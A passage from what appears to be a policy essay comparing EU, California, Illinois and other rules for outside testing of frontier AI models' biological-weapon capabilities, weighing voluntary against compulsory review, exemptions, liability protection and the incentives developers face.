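| Who is checked | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers |
| Who does the checking | Independent external evaluators under the Code, with exemptions; the European Commission can also test a model | The state attorney general enforces the law; it requires no outside evaluator | A new state office oversees developers; the law requires no outside evaluator |
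| From when | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the public sees | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that describes any role for third parties | Similar documents |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

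California's law mainly requires disclosure. A developer must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, which include a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons. It could truthfully answer that none were involved. That answer is still useful because customers and journalists can ask why, and a false answer can lead to a penalty.

For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum of $1 million for one violation would be 0.002% of revenue. The California fine would give the company little financial reason to delay a major launch, though a public finding that it had misled people about biological risk could harm it much more by reducing trust.

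Under Illinois's SB 315, an independent auditor would do the first kind of check, examining whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. Such an audit could expose a lapse like the one in which Anthropic left bioweapon filters off for contractor chats.

Two California proposals concern those who check AI systems or their developers, though neither would by itself require biologists to test new models. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, as drafted that year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits, and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

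Under 2026 legislation, a Virginia commission must examine whether a similar system of "independent verification organizations" could work in the state. Developers could volunteer to be checked by these expert bodies and would earn a seal of approval if they met the benchmarks, according to SecureBio. Connecticut has also passed a bill on such organizations, mattsbiodefense reports.

Supporters see verification organisations partly as protection from politics. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that accredited experts should do the technical checking and politicians should decide how to respond to the results. He made this argument after the US Supreme Court weakened the job protections of officials at independent agencies. Separating the roles would make it harder for an official to change a finding, although someone would still have to accredit the experts and could favour lenient ones.

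Customers have much less reason to avoid a model that might help a stranger make a weapon than one that might leak their data, because they would bear only a tiny share of the harm from the weapon. Developers would therefore probably need another incentive to seek a voluntary seal of approval for biosecurity.

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor would again check each company's practices. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a signatory would face no legal penalty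 under it for never letting an outsider test its model's biological abilities.

### Europe comes closest to requiring tests

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators for each serious risk, including chemical and biological weapons. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the Code is binding, and a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate its compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

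The Code has two exemptions from outside evaluation. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model for the risk in question. This avoids repeating a full evaluation for every minor update. However, the developer makes the comparison, so its own judgement about biological risk can determine whether outsiders test that judgement. For example, a developer that measured only virology knowledge might overlook a large gain in the new model's ability to operate biological design software.

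The second exemption applies when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't appoint any. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Such a search could easily fail in biology, where few groups have suitable tests. The exemption also gives a reluctant developer a reason to offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, unless the Commission reviews those terms as well as the outcome of the search.

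Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself when a developer's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and fine a company that refuses access. This is the clearest legal route to outside testing of a model's biological abilities, but the Commission decides whether to use it, and developers don't have to pass such a test before releasing a model.

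The Commission is paying for tests that could help it use this power. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it had joined a consortium, led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, that won a three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio will adapt existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones for threats those tests miss, establish human baselines, and build software to run evaluations consistently. It had earlier won an award from CAISI for similar work.

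That record makes SecureBio a sensible choice, but OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on its questions, so regulators and developers could miss the same threats. The consortium's other members could make this less likely if they review SecureBio's assumptions about threats as well as its software.

### Should outside review be compulsory?

Voluntary review has been useful. SecureBio and CAISI tested GPT-5.5 although no law required OpenAI to allow it, and companies may speak more freely to an evaluator they invited. New methods can also spread faster when adopting them doesn't require amending a statute.

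Voluntary testing is weak because developers choose whether to take part, and those that expect an embarrassing result have the most reason to decline. In 2025 Epoch AI found no information about biological evaluations at half the developers it examined. A developer that takes part can still cut the testing time short, as OpenAI did with SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio proposes a middle course in which the US government would require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submitted their models and addressed the risks evaluators found would also receive some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio would expect to gain work from such a policy, so it has a stake in the proposal.

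Suppose an evaluation would cost Larkfield, a fictional developer, $5 million, including the cost of delaying a launch. Larkfield thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model will lead to a $2 billion judgment against it. Complete protection from that judgment would be worth about $2 million, so Larkfield wouldn't volunteer for the legal protection alone. If taking part also brought in federal contracts that earned $4 million in profit, the benefits would total $6 million and Larkfield would volunteer. A rival with the same costs and legal risk but no government sales would still decline.

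The example shows why the two incentives work better together and where they fail. Some of the least careful developers may have no federal business. *Five Things*, by mattsbiodefense, describes a RAND study of seven AI agents choosing and operating biological software, in which GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, performed best. A foreign developer that gives its model away may have no American contract to lose, and US courts may struggle to reach it.

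Legal protection might also leave victims unable to claim compensation from the developer if a tested model contributed to an outbreak. The company would also have less reason to worry about dangers that the test hadn't covered. A narrower protection would reduce both problems. It could apply only to risks that evaluators had properly examined, and lapse if the developer hid evidence or ignored a serious warning. Somebody would have to judge whether the developer had dealt with each problem, and that judgement would be worth a lot of money to the company.

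SecureBio acknowledges that its plan leaves large questions open, including who may declare that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold and what should happen then. It also wants a national standard that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. An evaluator could tell the government that a model had these abilities, and the standard would determine which scientists could still use them.

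The usual objections to compulsory review are cost, delay, immature methods and box-ticking. Cost is the weakest of these for large developers. For a company at California's revenue threshold, even a new benchmark costing $500,000 would take only 0.1% of annual revenue. A laboratory uplift trial costs far more, so a law requiring one for every release would be hard to defend. Small developers could struggle to pay, which is a reason to keep revenue or capability thresholds in the law.

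Delay is a more serious problem, because a company can lose its lead during four weeks of testing. But this is partly because review is voluntary, so a careful developer that waits may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If the law required both to wait, neither could gain by skipping the test. The argument for mandatory review is weaker when the law doesn't cover the rival, and a rule would need an exception for urgent updates that fix a safeguard.

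The evaluation methods are immature. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* warns CAISI against evaluations that lack rigour or don't address the risks that matter most to the public. It advises starting from the worst outcomes, identifying the AI abilities that could lead to them, and only then writing tests. In RAND's study, according to mattsbiodefense, the leading models chose the right tool about 80% of the time but repeatedly failed when they had to combine those choices into a realistic piece of work. A law that set a passing score on tool selection would have measured only the easier task, and the results could have been misleading.

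This is a good argument against writing a particular test or score into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring access. A law could require developers to give qualified evaluators a helpful-only model, enough time and the right to publish a summary, while leaving the choice of tests to people who can revise them. Evaluators would also learn faster if they could study every major model instead of only those whose developers invited them.

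The objection that external review becomes box-ticking is the hardest to answer, because the problem gets worse when the law holds a company to its own promises. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises outside biologists 20 business days with each new model, and a rival's framework promises only to "consider external input where appropriate". Larkfield could face a penalty for allowing 15 days, while the rival could comply by holding one short meeting. Larkfield would then have good reason to adopt the rival's wording. A legal minimum for access would remove much of that incentive, since neither company could satisfy the law by promising less.
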